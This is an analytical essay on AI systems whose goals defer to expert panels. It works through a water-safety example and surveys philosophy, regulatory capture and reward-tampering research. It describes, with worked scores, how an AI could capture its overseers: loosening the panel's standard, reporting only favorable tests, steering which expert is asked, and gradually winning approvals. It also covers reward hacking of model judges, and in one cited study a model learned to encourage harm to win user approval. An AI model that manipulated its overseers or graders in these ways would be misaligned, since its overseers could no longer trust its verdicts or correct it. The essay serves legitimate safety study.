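# Capture of expert authorities by an AI that defers to their judgments

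## Goals that defer to experts, and what it means to capture the experts

An AI system defers to experts when part of its goal depends on what those experts decide. For example, a system might run 100 water treatment plants with the task of making their water "safe". Its designers appointed a panel of nine toxicologists to decide what is safe instead of defining the term themselves, and a plant's water counts as safe if a majority of the panel certifies it. The panel is the system's *designated authority*, the experts or institution whose judgments its goal refers to. Each ruling is a *verdict*, the authority's official answer on whether something falls under the goal term, which here is "safe".

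The AI can obtain a certificate by cleaning the water, but it may also be able to obtain one by influencing the panel, for instance by wearing down a doubtful member or helping to choose who fills the next vacancy. The AI has *captured* the panel if this influence makes the verdicts stop tracking the state of the water and serve the AI, which they exist to constrain. An AI that defers to experts connects two subjects that have been studied separately. Economists and political scientists have long studied how industries capture their regulators, and philosophers of language have argued about whether the meaning of an ordinary word can depend on experts.

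Designers would have good reasons to build the system this way. Nobody has a complete definition of safe water. A table of permitted concentrations omits compounds that no one has tested, and it goes out of date. Suppose toxicologists learn next year that a by-product of disinfection damages the kidneys at levels everyone had thought harmless. An AI that works from the panel has to change its treatment as soon as enough members change their votes, while one that works from the table keeps meeting the old limit until somebody rewrites the table. The panel can also rule on cases the designers never imagined, such as a drought in which the only available river carries a pesticide. Similar reasoning might lead a designer to let physicians decide what counts as "healthy" and a court decide what counts as "fair".

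### Words that depend on other people

People seem to do something like this whenever they use a word they could not define. In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam called it the division of linguistic labor. Many people wear gold rings, but few of them can tell gold from a good imitation. *Reference without Deference*, by the philosophers Cappelen and Deutsch, quotes a passage in which Putnam says that everyone to whom gold matters has to acquire the word "gold", but not the method of recognizing the metal. For that they can rely on "a special subclass of speakers". The community as a whole has the tests for gold, and different members know different parts of them.

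Four years later, Burge (1979) extended the idea from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the mental*, with a three-step thought experiment. In the first step, a patient has many true beliefs about arthritis: that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he gives up the belief.

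The second step keeps everything about the patient the same from birth up to that visit, including his body, his pains, and the words he hears and when he hears them. Only his community differs. Its doctors, dictionary makers and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

In his third step, Burge interprets that case. The word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis in the other community, and the patient has had no chance to learn the notion of arthritis from anyone. So he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true. The content of his belief differs between the two situations even though nothing inside him does, so the difference must come from his social surroundings.

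On a common reading, both arguments show that speakers defer to experts about what their own words mean. Curtis Brown writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Narrow Mental Content* that people assume others know better what belongs to a kind, and that what people are thinking about therefore depends partly on expert opinion.

Cappelen and Deutsch reject this reading. They point out that neither Putnam's essay nor Burge's uses the word "deference". Putnam claims that a person can use "gold" competently without being able to recognize gold, and that somebody in the community can recognize it. Neither claim makes the meaning of the word depend on an attitude towards experts. The doctors in Burge's case are incidental, because he stipulates that the word means something different in the second community. Cappelen and Deutsch get the same result without experts, using a proper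 name. Max knows a man called Alfred only as a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had been given that name and taken that job instead, Max would be thinking about the twin, even though nothing inside Max would be different.

Cappelen and Deutsch distinguish two kinds of deference. *Epistemic deference* means giving high credence to what experts say about a subject. They consider this uncontroversial, since anyone who wants to learn about arthritis should listen to people who know about it. *Semantic deference* means intending a word to refer to whatever the experts use it to refer to. They deny that anyone needs semantic deference to use a word with its ordinary meaning. A man who thinks religious gurus are the real authorities on arthritis still refers to arthritis when he uses the word, and so does a rebel who refuses to defer to experts because he thinks they are part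 of a system of repression. Some words have no experts to defer to, such as "tall", yet people still use them to talk about tallness.

They also ask which experts the received view refers to. A specialist who speaks only Mandarin may know more about arthritis than anyone alive, but it is hard to see how she could settle the meaning of an English word she has never heard. A linguist who knows the word's history may know nothing about joints. Even an English-speaking doctor, the obvious candidate, can be a world authority on the disease and still use the word sloppily or misunderstand it. If the relevant experts are the ones who use the word correctly, something other than those experts must already determine correct use.

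The received view has more support than this suggests. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, bases the case for it on how people behave. Speakers accept correction about the meanings of their words, and listeners hold them to the public meaning whatever they had in mind. Someone who says there are courgettes in the fridge when there are only cucumbers has said something false, even if he was thinking of the cucumbers. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, still give deference to experts as part of the reason why "beech" refers to beeches when used by somebody who cannot tell a beech from an elm. Cappelen and Deutsch's rebel shows that a single speaker can refuse to defer and still mean what everyone else means. It is less clear that a whole community could refuse correction and keep its technical vocabulary, though causal links between past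 and present speakers may be enough to explain how it could. Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, also explain the social side of meaning partly through causal and historical relations, without relying on deference to fix reference.

### What a designer can stipulate

The designers of the water system can proceed before this argument is settled. Cappelen and Deutsch observe that Max cannot make "dog" mean cat by intending to use it as his friend Bob does, even if Bob knows more about both animals. Their point concerns public language, which no single speaker controls. The designers are writing a rule for scoring outcomes, which can refer to anything they can identify, including the votes of nine people. Some building contracts similarly make a payment due once a named architect certifies the work. If a critic objects that "safe" does not mean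 "certified by the panel", the designers can agree and rename their goal without changing how the system behaves.

Stipulation also settles which experts count, though crudely. The nine people count because they hold the seats, so an incompetent toxicologist who gets appointed has one vote in nine, even if a better one in another country has none.

This differs from what ordinary speakers do, even on the received view. Thuns, following earlier work by Philippe De Brabanter and colleagues, considers a patient whose doctor diagnoses arthritis correctly but holds many false beliefs about the disease. The patient defers to the doctor epistemically by accepting the diagnosis, but Thuns argues that she defers to the medical community for the meaning of the word. Otherwise the doctor's confusions would become part of what she means when she tells her friends about her condition. *From Semantic Deference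 to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement* (De Brabanter and Leclercq 2013) makes the same division for a student who learns the word "synecdoche" from a teacher. The student trusts the teacher's claims, while the best experts in rhetoric determine what the word means. Ordinary deference therefore allows for any particular expert to be wrong, but a goal that equates safe water with certified water doesn't allow for the panel to be wrong. The panel has the roles of both the doctor and the medical community, so anyone who changes five votes changes what the goal requires.

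A designer might hope to avoid this by giving the instruction in plain English, without mentioning the panel. Mandelkern and Linzen argue, without claiming to settle the matter, that a language model's words may refer to things in the world because of how humans have historically used those words, regardless of what the model can recognize. If they are right, "safe" in an instruction to such a model may well refer to safety. But if the trainers score the system by the panel's certificates, it can still raise its score by getting certificates, whatever "safe" refers to.

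### Two goals that use the same panel

A goal can defer to a panel in more than one way, and a distinction from the philosophy of language makes the difference precise. Recanati (2000), in *Deferential Concepts*, considers a person who knows only that elms are deciduous trees called "elms". One could treat this person's concept as a description, "the tree called an elm", which picks out beeches in a possible world where everyone calls beeches "elms". Recanati prefers to say that the concept is about the kind of tree that people actually call elms in the setting where the speaker acquired the word. It then applies to that kind of tree in every possible world, whatever the inhabitants call it.

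An AI that plans faces the same choice when it compares possible futures. Let *C* be the number of plants that the panel certifies in a given future, and let *S* be the number whose water is safe in that future. A *verdict-tracking goal* scores the future by *C*. A *subject-tracking goal* scores it by *S* and treats the panel's verdicts only as evidence about *S*. As long as the panel judges well, *C* and *S* are nearly equal, and nobody could tell which goal an AI has by watching it. The scores diverge in futures where the panel certifies unsafe water or rejects safe water. If the members have come to accept a contaminant that damages kidneys, a future in which all 100 plants deliver it scores 100 on the verdict-tracking goal but may score 0 on the subject-tracking goal.

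For an AI with a subject-tracking goal, a verdict is only evidence. Suppose 90 percent of plants have safe water, and the panel certifies 95 percent of the safe plants and 10 percent of the unsafe ones. A certificate then raises the probability that a plant is safe from 0.90 to about 0.99, since 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.010) ≈ 0.988. If the AI has influenced the panel to certify everything, a certificate leaves the probability at 0.90, and an AI with a subject-tracking goal that knows how the certificate came about learns and gains nothing from it. For an AI with a verdict-tracking goal, that certificate satisfies the goal as well as one from a panel it hasn't influenced. How much such an AI would gain overall depends on how difficult it is to influence the panel compared with cleaning the water.

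The protection holds only if the AI keeps track of where its evidence came from. A system that treats every certificate as proof of safety, regardless of why the panel issued it, will behave like one with a verdict-tracking goal, whatever its designers intended.

A subject-tracking goal also needs a subject that is independent of the people who judge it, and not every goal term has one. *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism beyond natural-kind terms* looks for words on which speakers would defer to the nature of the referent over current usage and current experts. "Water" and "elm" are good candidates, because chemistry and botany can show that everyone was wrong. "Safe" is a mixed case. Toxicologists can discover what dose of a solvent injures a kidney, but how small a risk of injury a town should accept is partly a decision. What counts as "fair" is probably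 even more a matter of decision, and some designers may conclude that there is nothing to track except the verdict of a suitable authority.

Another option is to freeze the goal, so that water counts as safe if the panel, as it stood on the day of launch, would have certified it. The AI then gains nothing by changing the members' minds afterwards. But it also no longer benefits from anything the toxicologists learn after that day, and that benefit was a main reason for having a panel.

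### Goodhart's law

The gap between certificates and safe water is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once somebody optimizes it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy. Suppose cleaner water has usually led to more certificates across the treatments that plant managers have tried so far, most of which they chose in order to clean water. A system that searches widely for whatever produces certificates will find other ways to get them, and it will favor those ways wherever they are easier than cleaning the water. For example, it might clean only the taps from which inspectors draw samples. That would exploit the panel's procedure without changing the members' standards, and a better sampling plan can stop it. Capture goes further by changing the members themselves,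 and a better plan does not help much if they no longer want to adopt one.

### Regulatory capture

The economic literature on capture usually starts from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates primarily for its benefit, rather than mainly to protect the public. A state can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, above all keep out new competitors. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

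He also tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. The limits were looser in states with many trucks on farms, where farmers would have wanted them loose. They were also looser where the roads were better and where the average rail haul was long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation among the states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and to 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the railroad.

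Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers have identified it with the idea ever since. A later assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses, and gives the line about acquired regulation as the prime example. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object more broadly to economists after Stigler inferring capture from its supposed effects. Almost any regulation leaves some firms better off than others, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Under their narrower definition, regulation is captured when an industry's intent and action consistently or repeatedly direct it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own interests.

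From this they derive three requirements for anyone who claims that capture has occurred:

- The claimant has to offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the regulation ought to achieve that argument or evidence could show to be mistaken.
- Policy must have shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- The industry must have acted to bring the shift about, and intended it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

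These standards are demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases. They illustrate why the standards matter with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate attorney, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the railroads' regulator to increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof of capture, but it contains a prediction by an interested party. Proving capture would also require evidence that the regulator did what Olney expected.

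Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency, and weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but don't eliminate them. If an AI talks a water panel into passing three bad plants out of 100, the panel is weakly captured, and the town is probably still better off with it than without it. A panel that passes everything may be worse than none, since people trust its certificates. Carpenter and Moss call this kind of weakened enforcement corrosive capture, and distinguish it from the barriers to competitors that Stigler studied.

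### Where the AI case differs

A firm that lobbies its regulator wants a favorable ruling because it increases profit. The firm will stop lobbying if compliance turns out to be cheaper, and it may lobby for strict rules if they would hurt its rivals more than itself. An AI with a verdict-tracking goal wants the favorable ruling for its own sake, so no other outcome would serve it as well, and it has nothing to gain from a stricter panel. The AI may also capture the panel without spending money, in which case tracing payments would not reveal the capture.

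The difference also affects what counts as evidence. Carpenter and Moss warn against treating a motive as proof, and quote a P. D. James character on how every death looks suspicious to someone who considers only motive. The warning matters even more for a verdict-tracking AI, because its design gives it an incentive to influence its panel whenever that would raise its score. The system may not act on this incentive, either because it lacks the ability or because other parts of its training hold it back. The incentive therefore cannot help anyone tell whether a system has captured its panel or left it alone.

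A firm that has captured its regulator can usually still see a difference between the rule it got and the rule the public needed. When an AI's goal is scored by experts' verdicts, the score doesn't show that kind of difference. If the AI captures the experts who certify water plants, the control room will show 100 certified plants out of 100, as it would if the water were perfect.

### Telling capture from honest information

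The designers want the AI to influence the panel in some ways. It runs the plants and will often know more about the water than the toxicologists do. If members change their minds because it sends them good data, the arrangement is working. Carpenter and Moss's requirements suggest a two-part working test for distinguishing this kind of influence from capture.

The first part is whether the influence would have produced the certificate even if the water had been unsafe. Promising a panel member a well-paid post in return for a vote would have, but sending the panel every result from a new filter would not, because unsafe water would have given bad results and the panel would have refused. True information can fail this part too. Suppose unsafe water passes a single test 30 percent of the time. If the AI runs five tests and reports them all, unsafe water will show five passes about once in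 400 attempts. If it runs twenty and reports only five that passed, it can do so about three times in four, so the panel learns very little from the results even though they are all accurate.

The second part of the test, which takes the place of the industry's intent, is whether the AI would have exerted the same influence if doing so had made it lose certificates. If an AI passes on a flawed study in good faith, the panel may certify bad water. This is a serious error, but it is not capture if the AI would have passed on an equally good study that pointed the other way. Influence that fails both parts of the test is capture. The second part is hard to check for a company, since nobody can rerun its history. Developers can often run copies of an AI on matched cases, in which the same kind of evidence favors certification in one and refusal in the other, and compare what the copies send.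 The comparison is informative only if the AI behaves the same way when it is not being examined.

The first part requires evidence about the water from a source independent of both the AI and the panel, such as samples collected by an outside laboratory or the rate of kidney disease in the towns downstream. Agreement among the panel's nine members is not enough, because the same influence may have reached them all. The outside evidence corresponds to Carpenter and Moss's defeasible model of the public interest, and it may be just as open to dispute. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. Similarly, the designers of the water system could write down, before the system starts, what the panel is for and which findings would show that it had failed. This is feasible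 for kidney disease, but the designers may have no outside measure for a panel that rules on what is "fair".

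## When a deferring AI gains by changing its experts

An AI with a verdict-tracking goal will still clean the water if it cannot sway the panel or if cleaning is easier than swaying it. Whether it gains by changing the panel depends on how its actions affect the panel and how both affect its score.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make such connections precise by drawing a system as a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the AI's decision and its score each have a node. An AI can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that thing to its score, which means that the AI can affect the thing and the thing affects the score. The AI has no incentive to control which courses panel members took as students thirty years ago, because it cannot change them, even though they still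 shape the members' votes. It can change the typeface of its monthly reports, but this affects its score only if the typeface sways somebody's vote.

With a verdict-tracking goal, two paths lead from the AI's action to its score:

- action → water → certificates → score
- action → panel's standard → certificates → score

The designers want the AI to raise its score by improving the water. Capturing the panel can benefit the AI when changing the panel's standard also raises its score. Under a subject-tracking goal, the score comes directly from the water, so changing the standard changes the certificates but not the score.

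Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence what the user clicks. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system may gain by showing posts that stir strong emotions. The same analysis applies to the worry that an advanced AI would manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward.

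A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Showing that the incentive exists takes numbers, and the diagram has none. An arrow may stand for an effect too weak to matter, and the diagram cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses these diagrams only to rule incentives out.

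### Scores for cleaning and for influence

Suppose 60 of the 100 plants have safe water, and the panel certifies exactly those 60. The AI's score is the number of plants that count as safe, minus a penalty for each action it takes. This year it can clean the water for a penalty of 10, which raises both the number of safe plants and the number of certified plants to 80. Instead, it can talk the panel into a looser standard for a penalty of 2. The panel then certifies 95 plants, of which only 60 are safe.

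| Option | Safe plants | Certified plants | Cost | Verdict-tracking score | Subject-tracking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Clean the water | 80 | 80 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Loosen the standard | 60 | 95 | 2 | 93 | 58 |

With a verdict-tracking goal, the AI scores 23 points higher by loosening the standard than by cleaning. Better cleaning technology would not change its choice. Even if cleaning made the water safe at all 100 plants, it would score only 90 after the 10-point deduction. Loosening the standard also removes the AI's reason to clean, because only five plants would then lack a certificate. Cleaning could add at most 5 points and would still subtract 10.

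If influencing the experts to loosen the standard subtracts *c* points, loosening it scores 95 − *c*, which beats the 70 points for cleaning only when *c* is below 25. With a subject-tracking goal, loosening the standard scores 60 − *c*, which is worse than cleaning even when *c* is zero.

The risk of failure also lowers the AI's expected gain from trying to capture the panel. Suppose the attempt lowers the AI's payoff by 2 and, if it fails, leaves the panel's standard unchanged. To be better for the AI than cleaning, the attempt then needs a chance of success above about 34 percent, since 58 + 35 × 0.34 ≈ 70. If the panel responds to a failed attempt by withdrawing every certificate, the chance has to be above about 76 percent. Designers who cannot make their panel immune to influence may still be able to make attempting capture worse for the AI than cleaning.

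### What the incentive requires

The gain from influence depends on five conditions, and it disappears if any one of them fails:

- The panel gives its verdicts after the AI acts. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare two instructions. An AI that has to pursue whatever goal somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that goal. If it has to pursue whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write the goal itself.
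- The AI can influence the verdicts by some route other than the water. This takes no special access if the members read its reports.
- The score counts the verdicts as they then stand, whatever brought them about. Scoring by past or hypothetical verdicts would break this condition, though it creates difficulties of its own.
- The influence pays off within the AI's planning horizon. A campaign that takes three years is no use to an AI that plans one year ahead.
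- Moving the verdicts costs less than getting the same gain by improving the water.

Designers can't remove all of these conditions, because a panel that keeps up with new research has to meet several of them. Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AIs that learn their goals from people while already pursuing them. If humans can modify the learning process as it runs, the AI can almost certainly steer it.

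### Steering without persuasion

The AI may be able to gain by choosing which expert to ask, without changing anyone's mind. Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who will adopt whichever career goal a parent recommends. Pursuing the banker's goal earns 10 points and pursuing the doctor's goal earns 1. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child a point, whichever goal the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because that earns 9 points and asking the father earns 1, even though asking her is the worse choice by the standard of either goal.

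In another version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but an agent that hasn't asked them treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. In a simulation, such an agent learned to take the banker's money without asking either parent. It valued this at 4.9 points (half of 10, minus a 0.1 charge for moving), but by the standard either parent would have given, it was worth −0.1. A water AI could likewise put off asking the panel about a new contaminant if an unexamined plant scores higher than a rejected one.

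An AI can steer a panel without making it more lenient overall, so an auditor who checks only overall leniency can miss the steering. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play white or black in a chess game, depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, a panel could certify as many plants as before while becoming lax about contaminants that are expensive to remove and strict about those that are cheap to remove.

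### Standards that change over time

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study influence over many steps. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts, sees the world change and collects a reward at each step. Normally a single reward function scores every step. In their *dynamic reward* version, the rewards come from a person whose outlook can change, and the AI's actions may change it. They use individuals as examples but suggest that the model could also cover a group's combined preferences, and a panel's standard seems similar enough for the model to apply.

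In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently rates being left alone at 10 and the theories at −100. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he will rate the theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system scores each step by Bob's opinion at the time, converting him yields −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps, and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, so the system gains by converting him even though he would hate to become a conspiracy theorist.

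With a longer planning horizon, an AI can use slower kinds of influence and has more time to earn back the points it loses by using them. Suppose a campaign lowers the AI's score by 30 points once and permanently loosens the water panel's standard, while cleaning lowers the score by 10 points every year. Over one year, the campaign scores 65 and cleaning scores 70, but over two years, the campaign scores 160 and cleaning scores 140. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for influence that permanently switches a person from one reward function to another. If the average long-run reward after the switch is higher than the best the system could get without it, influence is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

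An AI with a longer planning horizon can also take delayed harms into account. Clickbait raises a user's engagement today but erodes their trust later, so only a system that plans for the short term gains by using it. If lax certificates led to kidney disease after five years and the panel then revoked them, an AI planning ten years ahead might leave the standard alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

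### Choosing which standard counts

Designers could instead change which of a person's successive outlooks counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the outlook, each based on a different notion of what it means for an AI to be aligned with someone whose preferences change. The table applies these rules to a panel.

| Rule | Standard that judges the water | Weakness, according to Carroll and colleagues |
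|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The panel's standard at each moment | Often rewards influence, especially over long horizons |
| Final reward | The panel's standard at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so gives influence a free hand |
| Initial reward | The panel's standard at the start | Can lock that standard in, and can still reward influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The standard the panel would have reached without the AI | Gives up on improving that standard, and can still reward influence |
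| Constrained real-time reward | The current standard, but the AI may not alter how it develops | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | The current standard, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the designers consider correct | Requires them to know it, and can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the panel could come to hold, none of which may rate the result below inaction | May permit nothing except inaction |

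The weakness of the initial-reward rule is the least obvious, since an AI that ignores all later changes of mind seems to have no reason to cause any. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI serving this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he comes to dislike, and keeps him there because he originally wanted it.

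Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight rules either invites undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. This is less discouraging for a water panel than it sounds. Their definition of influence covers any departure from what would have happened without the AI, including side effects, so it includes changing the panel's mind with honest test results. Their examples are small and constructed to show that a rule can fail, and can't be used to estimate how often one would. Carroll and colleagues also see nothing wrong with privileged reward where designers can pick a standard that leads to good behavior. Such a standard is probably easier to pick for a water panel than for a panel that rules on what is "fair".

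Another of their arguments applies to both kinds of panel. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do now but will want to do once she is moving. The rewards are exactly the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. A rule based only on the rewards must treat the two cases alike. Similarly, a panel that relaxes a limit because of sound new research can produce the same scores as one that relaxes it because the AI has worn the panel down.

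### Tracking the water instead of the verdicts

A subject-tracking goal removes the gain in the worked example, because loosening the standard then scores 58 and cleaning scores 70. It can also give the AI a reason to keep its experts accurate. Everitt and colleagues observe in their work on reward tampering that if something affects the score only by informing the AI's later choices, the AI's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

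For example, suppose 40 plants are in doubt, each with an even chance of being safe, and a refit that guarantees safe water subtracts 0.4 points. Refitting none of them scores 20 on average, and refitting them all scores 40 − 16 = 24. If an accurate panel identifies the bad plants, the AI refits about 20 and scores 40 − 8 = 32, which is 8 more than refitting them all. An AI that had talked the panel into passing everything would lose those 8 points. This fits a result in decision theory. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how, under standard conditions, a rational agent willingly leaves decisions to an expert who shares its values exactly when it expects the expert to be more accurate.

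The remedy fails if the AI has learned the wrong idea of safe water, and developers may have few examples to train it on except those the panel has judged. If the panel judged them all correctly, "safe" and "certified by the panel" fit the examples equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *goal misgeneralization* for an AI learning a goal that produces the intended behavior in training and testing but diverges from it in use. The AI is more likely to learn the wrong idea if the panel made mistakes. If the panel got 30 of 1,000 examples wrong, "certified by the panel" fits all 1,000 and "safe" fits only 970. The AI might then learn "certified by the panel", which is a verdict-tracking goal, or it might learn a fixed imitation of the panel's past judgments, including the mistakes.

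An AI can also gain by influencing experts who can block its plans, however well it understands safety. The argument for keeping the experts accurate assumes that their verdicts matter only as information, but a panel with a veto over cleaning projects affects the water directly. If the panel is about to reject a project that would raise the score from 60 to 70, the AI gains by changing the panel's mind as long as doing so lowers the score by less than 10. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, warn that even an agent with a correct objective may acquire secondary aims, such as tampering with its feedback or disabling an off-switch. Getting past the panel may do little harm when the AI is right about the water, but the veto exists to stop an AI that is wrong, and that AI has the same reason to get past the panel.

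### Asking the panel for permission

The designers could let the panel decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and refuse to count certificates that the AI obtained in other ways. An independent panel could use this power sensibly, for example by allowing a briefing on new toxicology but forbidding private messages to its two most doubtful members.

But a ruling that some influence is acceptable is another verdict. If the AI's score uses the ruling as it stands after the AI has acted, the AI can influence it like any other, and a captured panel can approve its own capture. Members who now believe that the old limit was needlessly strict will probably also believe that the AI helped them by persuading them. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, for example, he wants more conspiracy theories, and Carroll and colleagues point out that consulting him again periodically may not help, because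 he may confirm his new preference.

Requiring permission in advance is better, because the panel then answers before the influence takes effect, but it still allows gradual capture. Suppose the panel approves a briefing that may raise its limit for a solvent by 5 percent, and the slightly changed panel then considers the next such request. If each briefing has that effect, the limit roughly doubles after fifteen approvals, an increase the original panel might never have accepted in one step.

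The AI's wording of its request may also matter. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people liked a medical treatment better when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the odds were identical. Kanwal and Tran propose several requirements for the changes AI causes in people's values, including that people endorse the changes on reflection and that there are bounds against manipulation. A water panel would need such bounds as well as its own endorsement, because capture can produce the endorsement.

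A separate body could set the bounds and rule on the AI's requests. The AI would then have to win over two groups. If winning over each took 15 points, the total of 30 would exceed the 25-point limit in the worked example, and cleaning would be the better choice. The protection is much weaker if the same arguments sway both groups, because winning over the second then adds little to the total.

### Having an incentive without acting on it

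An AI that would gain by influencing its panel may never do so. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that an incentive exists for a behavior if it would increase the AI's reward during training. A system might not pursue that behavior for several reasons they list, including limited data, insufficient training and low capacity. Training can also settle on a fairly good strategy and never find a better one. If the water AI trained on a simulated panel whose standard never changed, it had no chance to learn that influencing the panel would increase its reward. Even without the incentive, a system can learn to manipulate by imitating human text.

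Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, find a similar gap in language models. When researchers make these models choose between pairs of outcomes, the choices are consistent enough to estimate how much each model values each outcome. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the models would do better work on realistic tasks in return for outcomes they valued highly. They conclude that coherent preferences in paired choices are no evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere.

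This is a good reason not to predict capture from the preferences a model reports. It is less reassuring about a model whose training reward came from the panel's verdicts, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned more reward, even if the model does not value certificates or understand why the behavior worked. If some of its early reports happen to make the members more lenient and earn more certificates, further training will tend to produce more reports like them. Only experiments with trained models can show how readily this happens.

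## What trained models have done to the people who grade them

Language models already learn from people's verdicts. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people grade a model's answers, and developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those grades. They then adjust the first model over many rounds to make answers with high predicted grades more likely. The developers may want correct answers, but each adjustment depends only on the grade.

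Models trained on people's grades are the nearest existing case to a water AI that trains on its panel's certificates. Experiments that compare the grades with the truth can show whether a model learned to improve its answers or to influence its graders, but they can't show that it acquired a verdict-tracking goal.

### How experts' judgment becomes a reward

Training needs far more grades than specialists have time to give. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that people who can write hard test questions are scarce, and that replacing old questions gets more expensive as models improve. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 therefore often wrote down grading criteria and had another model apply them. The criteria usually form a *rubric*, a checklist for one question with points for each item. A language model acting as *judge* marks each item as met or not, and the share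 of points earned becomes the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes criteria that practicing clinicians wrote for HealthBench, a test of medical advice. One criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

Experts' ratings can also shape the judge itself. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this. Senior practitioners assess AI answers in interviews and explain their reasoning, and a small group turns the transcripts into written standards. Other specialists apply those standards to a set of answers, and engineers revise the judge until it reproduces their labels. In a trial on AI answers about the news, the specialists' agreement on neutrality was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measured against their consensus, the judge had an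 F1 score of 0.86. F1 penalizes both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. Forum AI has an interest in the result because it builds such judges.

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) compared several judges with experts on 940 criteria before using them to train a model on medical data. Agreement for one of them, Qwen3-32B, was 0.76 on a similar chance-corrected scale. Such figures describe answers that nobody has yet optimized against the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a judge's score into three parts:

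score = true quality + bias + noise

Graders are biased toward long answers, flattery, and answers that claim to be correct. A model can raise its score by exploiting these biases without improving its answers. Researchers call this case of Goodhart's law *reward hacking*.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on approval from simulated users. In each round the model held conversations with users played by another language model, and the conversations that pleased or displeased them most became examples to imitate or avoid. The updated model then held new conversations, and the rounds continued until user satisfaction stopped rising. There were four settings:

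| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use or violence | To encourage the harm and even advise on how to do it |
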